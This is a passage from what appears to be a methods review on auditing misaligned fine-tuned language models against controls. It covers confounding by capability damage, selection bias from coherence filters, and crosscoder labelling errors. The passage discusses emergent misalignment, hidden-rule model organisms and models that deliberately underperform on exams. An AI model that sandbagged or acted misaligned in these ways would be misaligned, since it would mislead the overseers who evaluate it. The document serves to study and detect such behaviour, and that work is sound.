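Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens was less useful for uncovering the secrets of badly damaged models. They gave a language model ten of each car model's decisions, along with the output of an interpretability tool, and asked it to state the hidden rule. They then checked how well that rule predicted 90 further decisions. The logit lens tended to become more useful for the models whose MMLU and conversation scores improved most with retraining. Changes in the four capability and naturalness scores explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement, beyond what the depth of the rule explained.

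One rule depended mainly on the car's brand. With the original model, four of five attempts to infer the rule from logit lens output produced one based only on price, with 56% accuracy. In the less damaged version, "BMW" moved near the top of the lens's token lists when the brand led to a refusal. Four of five attempts then recovered a rule involving brand and price, with 74% to 77% accuracy.

Of the nine methods tested, including two simple baselines, only the logit lens showed a robust association. In the clinical models, the direction of the association depended on the bias. A related lens revealed more relevant tokens in race-biased models with better medical accuracy (rank correlation 0.49), but fewer in gender-biased models with better conversation scores (−0.40).

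Wang and colleagues also analysed 19 small models with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military conversations, from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). The rank correlation between MMLU score and the success of the logit lens was 0.76 when the lens read the models' own activations, but 0.16 when it read activation differences. In such a small sample, 0.16 is indistinguishable from zero.

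Even the correlation of 0.76 may not be an effect of capability, because the training method could have affected both the MMLU scores and the logit lens results. A randomly chosen model trained with DPO had a 90% chance of a better MMLU score than one trained on demonstrations or documents, and a 96% chance of a better logit lens result.

The original car models contain a clearer case of confounding. Those with better capability scores were easier to decode with almost every tool. They were also easier to decode with no tool at all, when the language model saw only ten correct examples of the rule being applied. A car model's MMLU score can't affect what someone learns from those ten examples, so something else had to be responsible. Wang and colleagues traced it to the complexity of the rule:

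capability loss ← complexity of the rule → difficulty of recovering it

Some decision trees look complicated but depend on a single feature of the car, because both branches at a fork lead to the same answer. Such rules are easy to guess, and learning them does less damage. The researchers measured complexity by how well the best one-feature rule could imitate the real rule. After they adjusted for this, the correlations between capability and recovery fell to around zero.

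They consider the retraining result safe from this problem because comparing two versions of a model with the same rule cancels the effect of any fixed property of that rule. That works only if complexity affects both versions equally. If complex rules also influence how much a model gains from retraining, some confounding could remain.

### Stratification and the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The simplest way to adjust for damage is *stratification*, which means analysing damaged and intact models separately, as with the two laboratories in the matching example. A hypothetical researcher has 100 deviant and 100 normal models and records whether a certain feature is active in each. Most of the deviant models are damaged, and most of the normal ones are intact.

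| | Active in deviant models | Active in normal models | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 1 |
| Intact | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 1 |
| All models | 68 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 4.5 |

The feature is active in 80% of damaged models and 20% of intact ones, whether or not they are deviant. The odds ratio between the feature and deviance is therefore (64 × 4) / (16 × 16) = 1 among the damaged models and (4 × 64) / (16 × 16) = 1 among the intact ones. With all the models together, it is (68 × 68) / (32 × 32), or about 4.5, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the feature is a mark of deviance.

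Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel introduced a standard way to combine the groups in 1959:

OR(MH) = Σ (aᵢdᵢ / nᵢ) / Σ (bᵢcᵢ / nᵢ)

In group i, the feature is active in aᵢ deviant models and inactive in bᵢ. It is active in cᵢ normal models and inactive in dᵢ. The group has nᵢ models in total. Each group contributes 256/100 = 2.56 to both the numerator and the denominator, so the result is 5.12 / 5.12 = 1.

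The formula gives a weighted average of the groups' odds ratios, with weight bᵢcᵢ / nᵢ for each group. This average is a good summary only if the odds ratios are similar. If the feature were active in 8 of the 20 intact deviant models instead of 4, the odds ratio among intact models would be about 2.7, and the combined odds ratio would be (2.56 + 5.12) / (2.56 + 1.92), or about 1.7. This describes neither group well, so the researcher should report the two groups' odds ratios separately.

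### What the adjusted figure means

Both 4.5 and 1 are calculated correctly. Which one answers the researcher's question depends on how the damage came about, and the table can't show that.

Damage can be a common cause if the researcher collects finished models and classes them as deviant by their answers. A badly damaged model may give harmful answers because it is confused, and the same damage may activate the feature:

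deviant answers ← damage → feature

The adjusted odds ratio of 1 then means the feature is no more common in models that misbehave than in equally damaged models that don't. The figure of 4.5 would mislead anyone looking for a mark of misbehaviour. This could happen in practice. Costa and Vicente's Qwen3 control, trained on secure code, lost some alignment and more than half of its coherence score. A researcher who saw only its answers might have counted it as mildly deviant.

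In an experiment, the researcher decides which models receive the deviant data, so damage that appears later can't have influenced that choice. If the deviant data does more damage than the control data, the damage is a consequence:

deviant data → damage → feature

The unadjusted comparison now gives the full effect of the deviant data, which makes the feature active in 68% of models instead of 32%. Someone deciding whether to use the data would want this figure. The adjusted comparison shows only whether the data affects the feature in any way other than through damage. An auditor looking for a sign specific to deviance would want the adjusted figure, because a feature that depends only on damage would also flag harmless models that were clumsily trained.

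Whether to adjust for a variable depends on the question. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in western Kenya, makes this point about regression models. If one risk factor causes another, the researcher should adjust for the earlier factor when estimating the effect of the later one, but should not adjust for the later factor when estimating the effect of the earlier one. In the same way, someone studying how damage affects activations should adjust for the training data, but someone studying the full effect of the training data shouldn't adjust for damage. Estimating both effects from a single model that includes both variables would give a wrong answer to at least one of the questions.

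Low scores can also be part of the deviance. A model that deliberately underperforms will do badly on MMLU even if it has forgotten nothing, and a model trained to give bad medical advice may answer medical exam questions wrongly for the same reason. Matching these models with normal models that score equally badly would be overmatching. Among low scorers, the adjusted comparison would be between models that sabotage their answers and models that don't know them, and the only deviant models among the high scorers would be those that hardly sabotage anything.

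To tell these cases apart, the researcher can check whether the model still has the ability. The researcher should test the clinical models on questions where their bias is irrelevant. A model suspected of underperforming could retake the same exam under different instructions, such as to predict what an expert would choose. If its score recovers, the knowledge was not lost. When Arcadia Alignment forced the deferential Qwen model to open a thinking block, the model could still use the block effectively, which suggests that training had changed its habits more than its ability to reason.

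### Why adjusting for a consequence can mislead

Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that adjusting for a consequence can make an effect look larger. Researchers often assume that it can only make an effect look smaller, and so is at worst cautious. In the paper's simulated example, education reduces smoking, which increases the risk of breast cancer. Education also increases the risk in other ways, which slightly outweigh the benefit from less smoking. Without adjustment, women with more education have a risk 2 percentage points higher. Adjusting for smoking raises the difference to 13 points, because it removes the benefit and leaves the harm.

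Damage could have a similar effect on activations. Suppose deviant data makes a feature 30 percentage points more likely to be active, but the damage it causes makes the feature 25 points less likely to be active. The full effect is an increase of 5 points. A researcher who adjusted for damage would find an increase of 30 points and might report that the training strongly affects the feature, although the feature would be of little use for recognising models trained that way. If damage lowered the probability by 40 points instead, the adjusted and full effects would have opposite signs.

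Adjusting for damage can also mislead when something besides the deviant data causes both the damage and the feature. Suppose there are 100 deviant and 100 control fine-tunes, and half of each set is trained with a high learning rate. The high learning rate always activates the feature and the deviant data has no effect on it, so the feature is active in half of each set. All the deviant models are damaged, but the controls are damaged only if their learning rate was high. Among damaged models, the feature is then active in 50 of 100 deviant models and in all 50 controls, so adjusting for damage makes it look as if deviant data suppresses the feature. Looking at the intact models doesn't correct the mistake, because none of them is deviant. Recording the learning rate and comparing models that share it would give the right answer. Discarding incoherent answers before a comparison carries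 a similar risk.

Smit and colleagues note that the odds ratio can change after adjustment even for a variable that is neither a confounder nor a consequence. Suppose damage is equally common in deviant and normal models. Among intact models, the feature is active in 20% of normal models and 50% of deviant ones, and among damaged models in 50% and 80%. The odds ratio is 4 in both groups. If the intact and damaged groups are the same size, the overall percentages are 35% and 65%, which gives an odds ratio of about 3.4. Both odds ratios are correct, but the difference in percentages is 30 points within each group and overall. Differences in percentages are therefore safer for judging how much an adjustment has changed a result.

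Finally, an adjustment for capability loss is only as good as the measure of that loss. In one experiment by Nutter and colleagues, a Qwen model trained on synthetic documents and its control both averaged 38 on tests of knowledge, science, instruction-following and tool use. But on GSM8K, the control solved 82% of the problems and the other model solved 3%. A researcher who stratified by the average score would have treated the two models as equally capable.

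### Training models that separate damage from deviance

When researchers can train new models, they can try to produce the deviance without the damage. Nutter and colleagues do this with a method they call grafting. Instead of training the chat model on synthetic documents, they train the version from before chat training and then add the resulting change in weights to the chat model:

W(grafted) = W(chat) + ΔW

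They compared the methods by implanting five false claims in Qwen3-14B. To make the comparison fair, they used an early checkpoint of the ordinary fine-tune in which the claims were about as strongly implanted as in the grafted model.

| Model | Belief in the false claims | Capabilities | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chat model | 9.8 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tune | 84.2 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
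| Grafted model | 81.8 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

The false beliefs are about equally strong in the two altered models, but the grafted model lost less than a point of capability and the ordinary one lost more than twelve. Most of the ordinary model's loss was therefore not necessary to produce the beliefs. Matching the models on belief strength matters because grafting sometimes produces a weaker behaviour. With the AuditBench behaviours in Llama, the grafted models scored 42.5 for showing the behaviour and the ordinary ones 74.6, so the grafted models may be less damaged partly because they are less deviant.

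Merging is less useful for this purpose, even though it improves benchmark scores. The merging formula is the same as

W = W(start) + q [W(fine-tuned) − W(start)]

so merging shrinks the whole change in weights without altering its direction. For small changes, the activation difference should shrink in roughly the same way, with the damage and the deviance still mixed in about the same proportions. The merged model can behave much better only because answers don't respond in proportion to the weights. A bias may survive a 20% reduction in the update that is enough to repair some of the model's medical accuracy.

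The researcher could also produce the damage without the deviance, for instance by fine-tuning a control on harmless data with a high learning rate until its scores match the deviant model's on several tests, including GSM8K. The grafted model needs its own control, made by grafting a change learned from accurate documents, because grafting may itself alter activations. If a feature is active in the damaged control but not in the grafted deviant model, it probably reflects damage. If it is active in the grafted deviant model and in neither control, damage is an unlikely explanation.

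## Selecting models and answers after training

Researchers usually discard a damaged model's incoherent answers before they count the misaligned ones. Many also discard training runs that failed to produce the intended behaviour and test questions that never elicited it. They make these choices after training, so the choices may depend on its effects. The remaining models and answers can then show associations that are absent from the full set.

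### Colliders and selection bias

In an invented example, a laboratory does 400 training runs. Half of them leave a readable trace in the model's activations, and half preserve the starting model's capabilities. The two properties are independent, so each of the four combinations occurs in 100 runs. The laboratory publishes every model that has at least one of the two properties.

| | Readable trace | No readable trace |
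|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | 100 published | 100 published |
| **Low capability** | 100 published | 100 unpublished |

Among the 300 published models, 50% of the capable ones have the trace, compared with 100% of the others. This difference comes entirely from leaving out the 100 unpublished models, but it could be mistaken for evidence that damage leaves traces. Every published model has at least one of the two properties, so those that aren't capable must all have the trace.

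Publication is a *collider* here, which means a variable that two others influence:

trace → publication ← capability

Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, use *selection bias* for the error that comes from selecting on such a variable, called a collider, or adjusting for it. One of the collider's two causes must be the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other must be the outcome or a cause of the outcome. Adjusting for a collider can create a false association, while adjusting for a confounder, which is a common cause rather than a common effect, removes one.

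Joseph Berkson pointed out in 1946 that two diseases unrelated in the population can be associated among hospital patients, because either can put a person in hospital. The coffee study had a similar problem, since digestive trouble made people drink less coffee and also made them more likely to become controls.

Random assignment doesn't prevent bias from selection that happens afterward. Hernán and colleagues describe a trial of an HIV treatment in which some patients drop out because of side effects and others because they are very ill. Treated patients who stay despite side effects are less likely to be very ill, so the treated patients who remain are healthier on average than the untreated ones, and a useless treatment appears to prevent AIDS. A trial that recruits volunteers before randomly assigning treatment doesn't have this problem, although its result may not hold for other people.

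In a fine-tuning experiment, choosing the test questions before training can't favour either model, but dropping some of the answers after training can.

### The coherence filter

In most studies of emergent misalignment, a language model acts as judge and scores each answer's alignment and coherence separately from 0 to 100. Dubiński and colleagues drop answers that score 50 or less for coherence, then count the remaining answers that score below 30 for alignment as misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, explains that a minimum coherence score keeps degenerate text from counting as misaligned. This is sensible because gibberish is weak evidence of a model's intentions.

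However, coherence is a *post-training variable*, meaning something researchers measure after fine-tuning that the fine-tuning may have changed. If the deviant model is less coherent than its control, the filter removes more of its answers, and possibly answers to different kinds of question:

fine-tuning → coherence ← type of question → misalignment

Filtering out incoherent answers can make two equally misaligned models appear to differ. Suppose a control and a deviant model each give 500 answers to ordinary questions and 500 to provocative ones. Both are misaligned in 2% of the ordinary answers and 10% of the provocative ones, or 6% overall. The control's answers are all coherent, so its measured rate is 6%. The deviant model answers 400 of the ordinary questions incoherently. The filter leaves 100 of its answers to ordinary questions, 2 of them misaligned, and all 500 of its answers to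 provocative questions, 50 of them misaligned. Its measured rate is therefore 52 out of 600, or 8.7%. If the 400 incoherent answers had been to provocative questions instead, its measured rate would have been 3.3%.

Domingues and colleagues found that the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points on average. They warn that such losses leave a "smaller and possibly skewed subset of responses".

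The filter can also distort activation differences if researchers average activations over each model's remaining answers. In the example, provocative questions account for five-sixths of the deviant model's remaining answers but only half of the control's. The averages would differ even if the two models had identical activations on every question. Researchers can avoid this by having both models read the same text.

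Other exclusions have similar effects. For models trained on insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues first remove answers that consist mostly of code, and for models trained on poisonous recipes, they remove recipes. They also raise the coherence threshold from 50 to 99 for answers that have to fit a code template. Their misalignment rates with and without that template are therefore calculated from answers selected by different rules.

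They drop refusals too, because the judge labels a refusal with a word instead of an alignment score. Suppose a control refuses 40% of dangerous requests, a deviant model refuses none, and 5% of the answers each model gives are harmful. Both models then have the same rate of harm among scored answers, but the deviant model responds harmfully to 5% of all requests and the control to 3%. Domingues and colleagues keep refusals in the total for behaviours such as giving dangerous instructions, where refusing is the right response. They exclude refusals only for behaviours such as hallucination, where the judge must compare an answer with known facts.

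### A control that became misaligned

A small project in 2026 shows how much a result can depend on which answers a researcher counts. It began as a study of a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model trained on bad medical advice and then on 10,000 benign conversations. The control was a copy of the original Qwen model trained only on the benign conversations. Dubiński and colleagues had created these conversations by taking the openings from a public dataset of helpful chat and using GPT-4.1 to write the final replies.

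In an early test, the control gave misaligned answers 4.65% of the time, compared with 3.28% for the model that had also trained on bad medical advice. The researcher then tried system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. Medical system prompts should have brought out any misbehaviour left over from the medical training. Instead they reduced the control's rate to between 0.66% and 1.25%.

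The cause was Qwen's chat template. When nobody supplies a system prompt, the template inserts one that identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. All 10,000 training examples therefore contained this identity line, and so did the test condition the researcher considered neutral. The medical prompts replaced the line, which removed the trigger.

The researcher then asked the control 26 questions, 50 times each, with and without the identity line. A judge scored the answers, and only those with a coherence score above 50 could count as misaligned.

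| | With the line | Without the line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers generated | 1,300 | 1,300 | |
| Eligible answers | 1,084 | 1,257 | |
| Misaligned answers | 46 | 24 | |
| Misaligned, as a share of eligible answers | 4.24% | 1.91% | 2.33 points |
| Misaligned, as a share of all answers | 3.54% | 1.85% | 1.69 points |
| Average of the 26 questions' rates among eligible answers | 4.99% | 2.08% | 2.91 points |

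The starting model gave no misaligned answers in either condition, and all 1,300 of its answers were eligible. The benign fine-tuning had therefore made the model sensitive to a line that had no measurable effect before. Anyone who used this control with Qwen's default settings would have compared a deviant model with a mildly deviant one.

The line doesn't explain why the control was misaligned about 2% of the time without it. The conversations may not have been entirely benign. GPT-4.1 rewrote only the final replies, and an audit had judged that about 6% of the preferred replies in the public dataset were not harmless. The fine-tuning may also have undone some of Qwen's safety training. The project didn't test either explanation.

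### Three gaps from the same answers

The identity line also made the control less coherent, so the filter dropped 216 answers with the line and 43 without it. This is why the gap among eligible answers is larger than the gap among all answers. The shares of all answers correctly measure how often a user would receive a coherent, misaligned answer, with no missing data. The shares of eligible answers estimate how often the model is misaligned when it is coherent, but the two conditions may be coherent on different questions.

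Averaging the per-question rates partly corrects for this. It is equivalent to *inverse probability weighting*, in which each remaining case also stands in for similar cases that dropped out. Hernán and colleagues illustrate the method with four similar women, three of whom leave a study. The one who stays had a one in four chance of remaining, so she counts four times. Likewise, if 25 of the 50 answers to a question are coherent, each coherent answer counts twice. Every question then has the same influence in both conditions.

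The weighting is accurate only if the dropped answers to a question would have been misaligned as often as the ones that remain. A researcher can check this assumption by reading a sample of the dropped answers, although it may be hard to tell whether a muddled answer is misaligned. Epidemiologists can't check such an assumption, because they never learn what happened to the patients who left a study.

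Worst-case bounds avoid the assumption by counting the dropped answers first as all aligned, then as all misaligned. With the identity line, the misalignment rate is 46 / 1,300, or 3.5%, in the first case and (46 + 216) / 1,300, or 20.2%, in the second. Without the line, the range is 1.8% to 5.2%. These ranges overlap, so the counts alone can't show that the line increased misalignment. The rate with the line could be anywhere from 1.6 percentage points lower to 18.3 points higher than the rate without it.

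The result would reverse only if more than half of the answers dropped without the line were misaligned, but fewer than a tenth of those dropped with it. This seems unlikely, because both sets are incoherent answers by the same model to the same questions. If the dropped answers were misaligned at the same rate in both conditions, the gap would be at least 1.69 points, whatever that rate was.

The effect also appeared in two more training runs with different random seeds, with average gaps of 4.2 and 3.7 points, but this was one small project with three seeds and a single small model. The researcher had written 18 of the 26 questions after noticing that misalignment in earlier tests came from only a few questions. The average gap was 4.19 points on those 18 questions and 0.04 on the eight standard ones, so a study that used only the standard questions would probably have missed the effect.

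The choice of answers mattered for activations too. The researcher first used a tool to describe in words the activations from randomly chosen answers. The descriptions contained no sign of harm, but hardly any of the answers were misaligned. The descriptions for misaligned answers differed clearly from those for aligned ones. However, the answers themselves also differed, so the tool may have been describing only the harmful text, rather than something harmful in the model beyond it.

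### Keeping the models that worked

Researchers often adjust a model organism's training until the behaviour appears, then study only the successful models. They have to do this when testing a tool for finding the behaviour, because a model without the behaviour can't serve as a positive case. The selection is a problem when they compare the successful models with controls that didn't have to pass any test.

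Suppose a researcher trains 40 models on deviant data and 40 on good data, half of each group with a high learning rate. The behaviour appears in 18 of the 20 deviant models with a high learning rate and 2 of the 20 with a low one. The researcher keeps these 20 models and all 40 controls. A feature that depends only on a high learning rate will then be active in 90% of the deviant models and 50% of the controls, even though the deviant data has no effect on it:

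deviant data → behaviour ← learning rate → feature

Keeping or discarding models in pairs removes this error. If each deviant model has a control with the same learning rate, and the researcher discards both whenever the deviant model fails to show the behaviour, the feature will be active in 90% of the models in each group. The result applies only to the kinds of run that produce the behaviour, so a researcher who wants to know the effect of the deviant data in general should analyse all 80 models, including the failures.

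Raising the learning rate is a realistic way to get a stronger organism. Turner and colleagues raised both the learning rate and the adapter's strength when they trained Qwen-14B models with a single very small LoRA adapter. The models gave misaligned answers 9.5% to 21.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Over 99.5% of their answers were coherent, so worst-case bounds would be less than half a percentage point wide. But a control trained at an ordinary learning rate would differ from these models in learning rate as well as data.

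Selecting controls by their good behaviour is also risky, because a deviant model can pass a test that lacks its trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template.

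A model can give almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions even if no good data was mixed into its training set. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models entirely on bad medical advice, with an instruction in every prompt to put the answer between two tags. At most 1% of their answers were misaligned without that instruction, compared with 12.2% to 22.8% with it. A researcher who selected normal models after training using only the standard questions could accept any of these three as a control.

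Choosing among a model's saved checkpoints can exaggerate its difference from the control by chance alone. Suppose a deviant model has a true misalignment rate of 5% at each of ten checkpoints, and the researcher scores 200 answers from each. The highest of the ten measured rates will be about 7.5% on average. If the researcher compares that checkpoint with the control's final one, some or all of the excess over 5% could disappear in a repeat test. Scoring fresh answers from the chosen checkpoint corrects the estimate of its rate. The control should also come from the same training step.

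### Choosing questions by their answers

Nadaf points out that the original emergent misalignment study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Nadaf therefore reports every rate with the questions used to measure it.

Selection can produce a gap of this size even if all the questions are equally likely to draw misaligned answers. Suppose a deviant model is misaligned 6% of the time on each of 48 questions, and the researcher collects ten answers to each. A typical result would be no misaligned answers on 26 questions, one on each of 16, two on each of 5, and three on the last, for a total of 29 out of 480, or 6%. The eight questions with the most misaligned answers have 15 out of 80, or 19%. A control with the same true rate would average 6% on those eight questions, because the researcher chose them using the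 deviant model's answers, not the control's. The researcher would report a gap of 13 points between two equally misaligned models.

The eight standard questions probably provoke more misalignment than most questions would, since many later studies have found high rates with them in newly trained models. But they may still elicit it more readily from some deviant models than from others. The same concern applies when researchers use test answers from one model organism to look for a mechanism in several, as one study of shared circuits did.

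Researchers may also disagree about which misaligned answers should count. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets, including fiction and database queries. The usual judge marked some answers as misaligned because the model had replied to a serious question with a rambling story or a query. Hao and Andrews gave the judge a description of each training dataset and told it to ignore this kind of carry-over from training, which lowered the measured rates of misalignment.

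One of the original study's authors replied that a few such answers matter little when the aim is to show that emergent misalignment exists. They matter much more when researchers claim that one model is more misaligned than another, because one model may simply carry over more of its training material. The adjusted judge could introduce a new difference between the models, though, if it allows for fiction only when scoring the model trained on fiction. To avoid this, researchers could give the judge descriptions of both training datasets with every answer, without saying which model wrote it.

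### Fixing and reporting exclusions

Small details of a scoring rule can greatly change the measured misalignment rate. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and different treatments of scores exactly on a threshold, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Nadaf found that one judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so many answers can share a single score. If that score is 30, changing the cutoff for misalignment from "below 30" to "30 or below" reclassifies all of them. Published rules differ in how they treat scores exactly on a threshold. Nadaf accepts a coherence score of exactly 50, whereas Dubiński and colleagues exclude it, and the Qwen project counted an alignment score of exactly 30 as misaligned.

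Researchers should therefore write down the thresholds, the order of the filters and the treatment of refusals before they see any answers from the trained models. They can repeat the analysis with other thresholds to see how much the result depends on them. Domingues and colleagues use three coherence thresholds and five misalignment thresholds, and check whether the ranking of their models changes. A comparison of two models needs a stricter check, because the gap between them can shrink a lot without changing which model is worse.

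Reporting the number of answers at each stage lets readers calculate other rates. Suppose a model gives 1,200 answers, of which 900 are coherent, and 54 of those are misaligned. The misaligned answers are 6% of the coherent ones and 4.5% of the total. If all the incoherent answers were misaligned too, the rate would be 29.5%. With bounds this wide, a small difference between this model and another could come from the filter, even if the true rate is well below 29.5%.

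Coherence scores can also strengthen a result. When Nadaf removed a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. The average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so it is very unlikely that the rate fell because the intervention turned misaligned answers into gibberish, which the coherence filter then excluded.

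## When the measuring tool treats the two models differently

A comparison with a well-matched control and no discarded answers can still go wrong if the measuring tool makes different errors on the two models. This is called *differential measurement error*. With confounding, the groups really differ, but for another reason. With selection bias, the cases left in the study really differ, although the full set may not. With differential measurement error, the recorded difference may not exist in the models at all. A tool that makes the same errors on both models usually makes a real difference look smaller, but different errors can make identical models look different.

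### A blood test for ovarian cancer

In 2002 a research group reported in *The Lancet* that protein patterns in blood could identify ovarian cancer, even at an early stage, with almost no errors. The paper received wide media coverage and a few thousand citations, according to *Advances in Proteomic Technologies and Its Contribution to the Field of Cancer*. The group used a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by the ratio of their mass to their charge and records the signal strength at each ratio. A computer program then looked for ratios where the signal differed between patients and healthy women. The group published its raw data and later added more, so others could check the result.

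Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) argue in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* that the patterns probably came from how the laboratory processed the samples. In one data set, the signals at just two ratios, 2.79 and 245.2, separated patients from healthy women perfectly. But a ratio of 2.79 is far too low for a protein, and well outside the range where the machine is reliable. A perfect separation in a region that should contain only noise suggests that the laboratory handled the two groups differently.

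Another team seemed to have replicated the result. It chose 18 ratios that separated the groups in one data set, and the same 18 separated them perfectly in a data set from new patients. Baggerly and colleagues found that 18 ratios chosen at random did almost as well. A real marker of cancer should also differ in the same direction in both data sets, but at 13 of the team's 18 ratios, the signal was stronger in patients in one data set and stronger in healthy women in the other.

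In a later data set from a better machine, the laboratory had run all the healthy samples before any of the cancer samples, and the machine broke down late in the run. One signal was strong in the healthy women and in half of the patients but weak in the other half, which fits the timing of the breakdown better than the disease. The original group replied that it had planned this order and had never claimed to randomise it. Baggerly and colleagues answered that a claim of perfect accuracy means little unless the order is balanced or random, and they blamed the design of the studies rather than the technology.

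The same mistake is easy to make with language models. A researcher might score the control's answers in March and the deviant model's in May, after the company that runs the judge has updated it. Or one model might run at a lower numerical precision because a different script loaded it. Running both models with the same software and settings, and scoring their answers in a single shuffled batch, prevents these errors.

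### How a crosscoder labels features

A measuring tool can also favour one model because of the way it was trained. The best-documented example is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. In the version for comparing models, both models read the same text, and the crosscoder turns their two activation vectors into a single list of feature strengths, most of them zero. It then reconstructs each model's activations from that list:

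h̃(start) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(start) + b(start)

h̃(tuned) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(tuned) + b(tuned)

The strength fⱼ of feature j is the same in both lines, but each model has its own decoder vector dⱼ, which gives the feature's direction and size in that model, and its own constant b. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model, its decoder vector for the starting model should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore label features by comparing the lengths of the two vectors:

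Δⱼ = ½ · [1 + (‖dⱼ(tuned)‖ − ‖dⱼ(start)‖) / max(‖dⱼ(tuned)‖, ‖dⱼ(start)‖)]

Δ is 1 if the feature belongs only to the fine-tuned model, 0 if it belongs only to the starting model, and 0.5 if the lengths are equal. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* counts a feature as exclusive to the fine-tuned model if Δ is at least 0.9.

### Two ways to get a false label

The original crosscoder keeps its list of features short by adding a penalty, called an L1 penalty, to the reconstruction error:

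μ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(start)‖ + ‖dⱼ(tuned)‖)

The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper shows that this penalty can make a concept that both models have look exclusive to one.

*Complete shrinkage* happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the starting model, and the training penalty removes it from the starting model's reconstruction. In a simplified, invented example, the concept has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the starting model. Suppose training minimises (s − d)² + 0.6d for each model, where s is the true strength, d is the length of the decoder vector and 0.6d is the penalty. The best length is s − 0.3, which is 0.7 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the starting model. These lengths give a label of 1, but the true strengths would give 0.85, which is below the cutoff.

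*Latent decoupling* happens when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. ("Latent" is the paper's word for a feature in the dictionary.) If both decoder vectors have length 1 and the feature's strength is 1, the penalty for a single shared feature is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, leaving out μ. The penalty for two separate features is 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1), which is also 2. The penalty therefore does not steer the crosscoder away from learning separate features and labelling each as exclusive to one model.

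Researchers studied a crosscoder trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. Among the features that supposedly belonged to only one of the two models, they found 109 pairs, with one feature from each model, that pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly on different texts. These pairs may reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept, but not a concept that only one of them has.

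### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To find false labels, the researchers check whether a supposedly exclusive feature also helps to explain the other model's activations. Their test, latent scaling, finds the multiple β of the feature that best fits the starting model, by minimising

Σ ‖β fⱼ(x) dⱼ(tuned) − h(start, x)‖²

over many texts x. It does the same for the fine-tuned model and takes the ratio ν = β(start) / β(tuned). A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. For example, suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens. The concept is present in the fine-tuned model's activations on 90 of them and in the starting model's on 72, always at the same strength. The ratio is 72/90, or 0.8, so the feature is largely shared, whatever its label.

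The test can also identify the cause. The concept should appear in the part of the starting model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct if the cause is complete shrinkage, and in the reconstructed part if it is latent decoupling, because other features represent it there.

The proposed remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps only the nk strongest feature activations, an average of k per input, and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes long decoder vectors, so there is less pressure to shrink the weaker one. The limit also discourages splitting a shared concept, because the split uses two of the nk activations instead of one.

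The researchers compared the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. The table shows how many features each crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those labels were false, meaning that ν was above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1 penalty: labelled | L1 penalty: false | BatchTopK: labelled | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
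| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who trusted the labels from the L1 crosscoder would have concluded that chat training had created thousands of new features, when at least half of them were shared with the earlier model. The labels also failed a causal test in Gemma. The researchers added sets of features to the earlier model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the real chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest labels closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the features with the highest labels did no better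 than the rest.

The medical and reasoning models are the closest to the narrow fine-tunes that safety researchers study. BatchTopK had no false positives for these models because it labelled no features as added by fine-tuning. That is weak evidence that fine-tuning added none, since latent scaling gave a ratio below 0.2 for 13 features in the medical model that the label had missed. The crosscoder's dictionary is also incomplete. Over full answers in Gemma, the part of the chat model's activations that it couldn't reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the change in behaviour as the part it could.

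### Newer crosscoders

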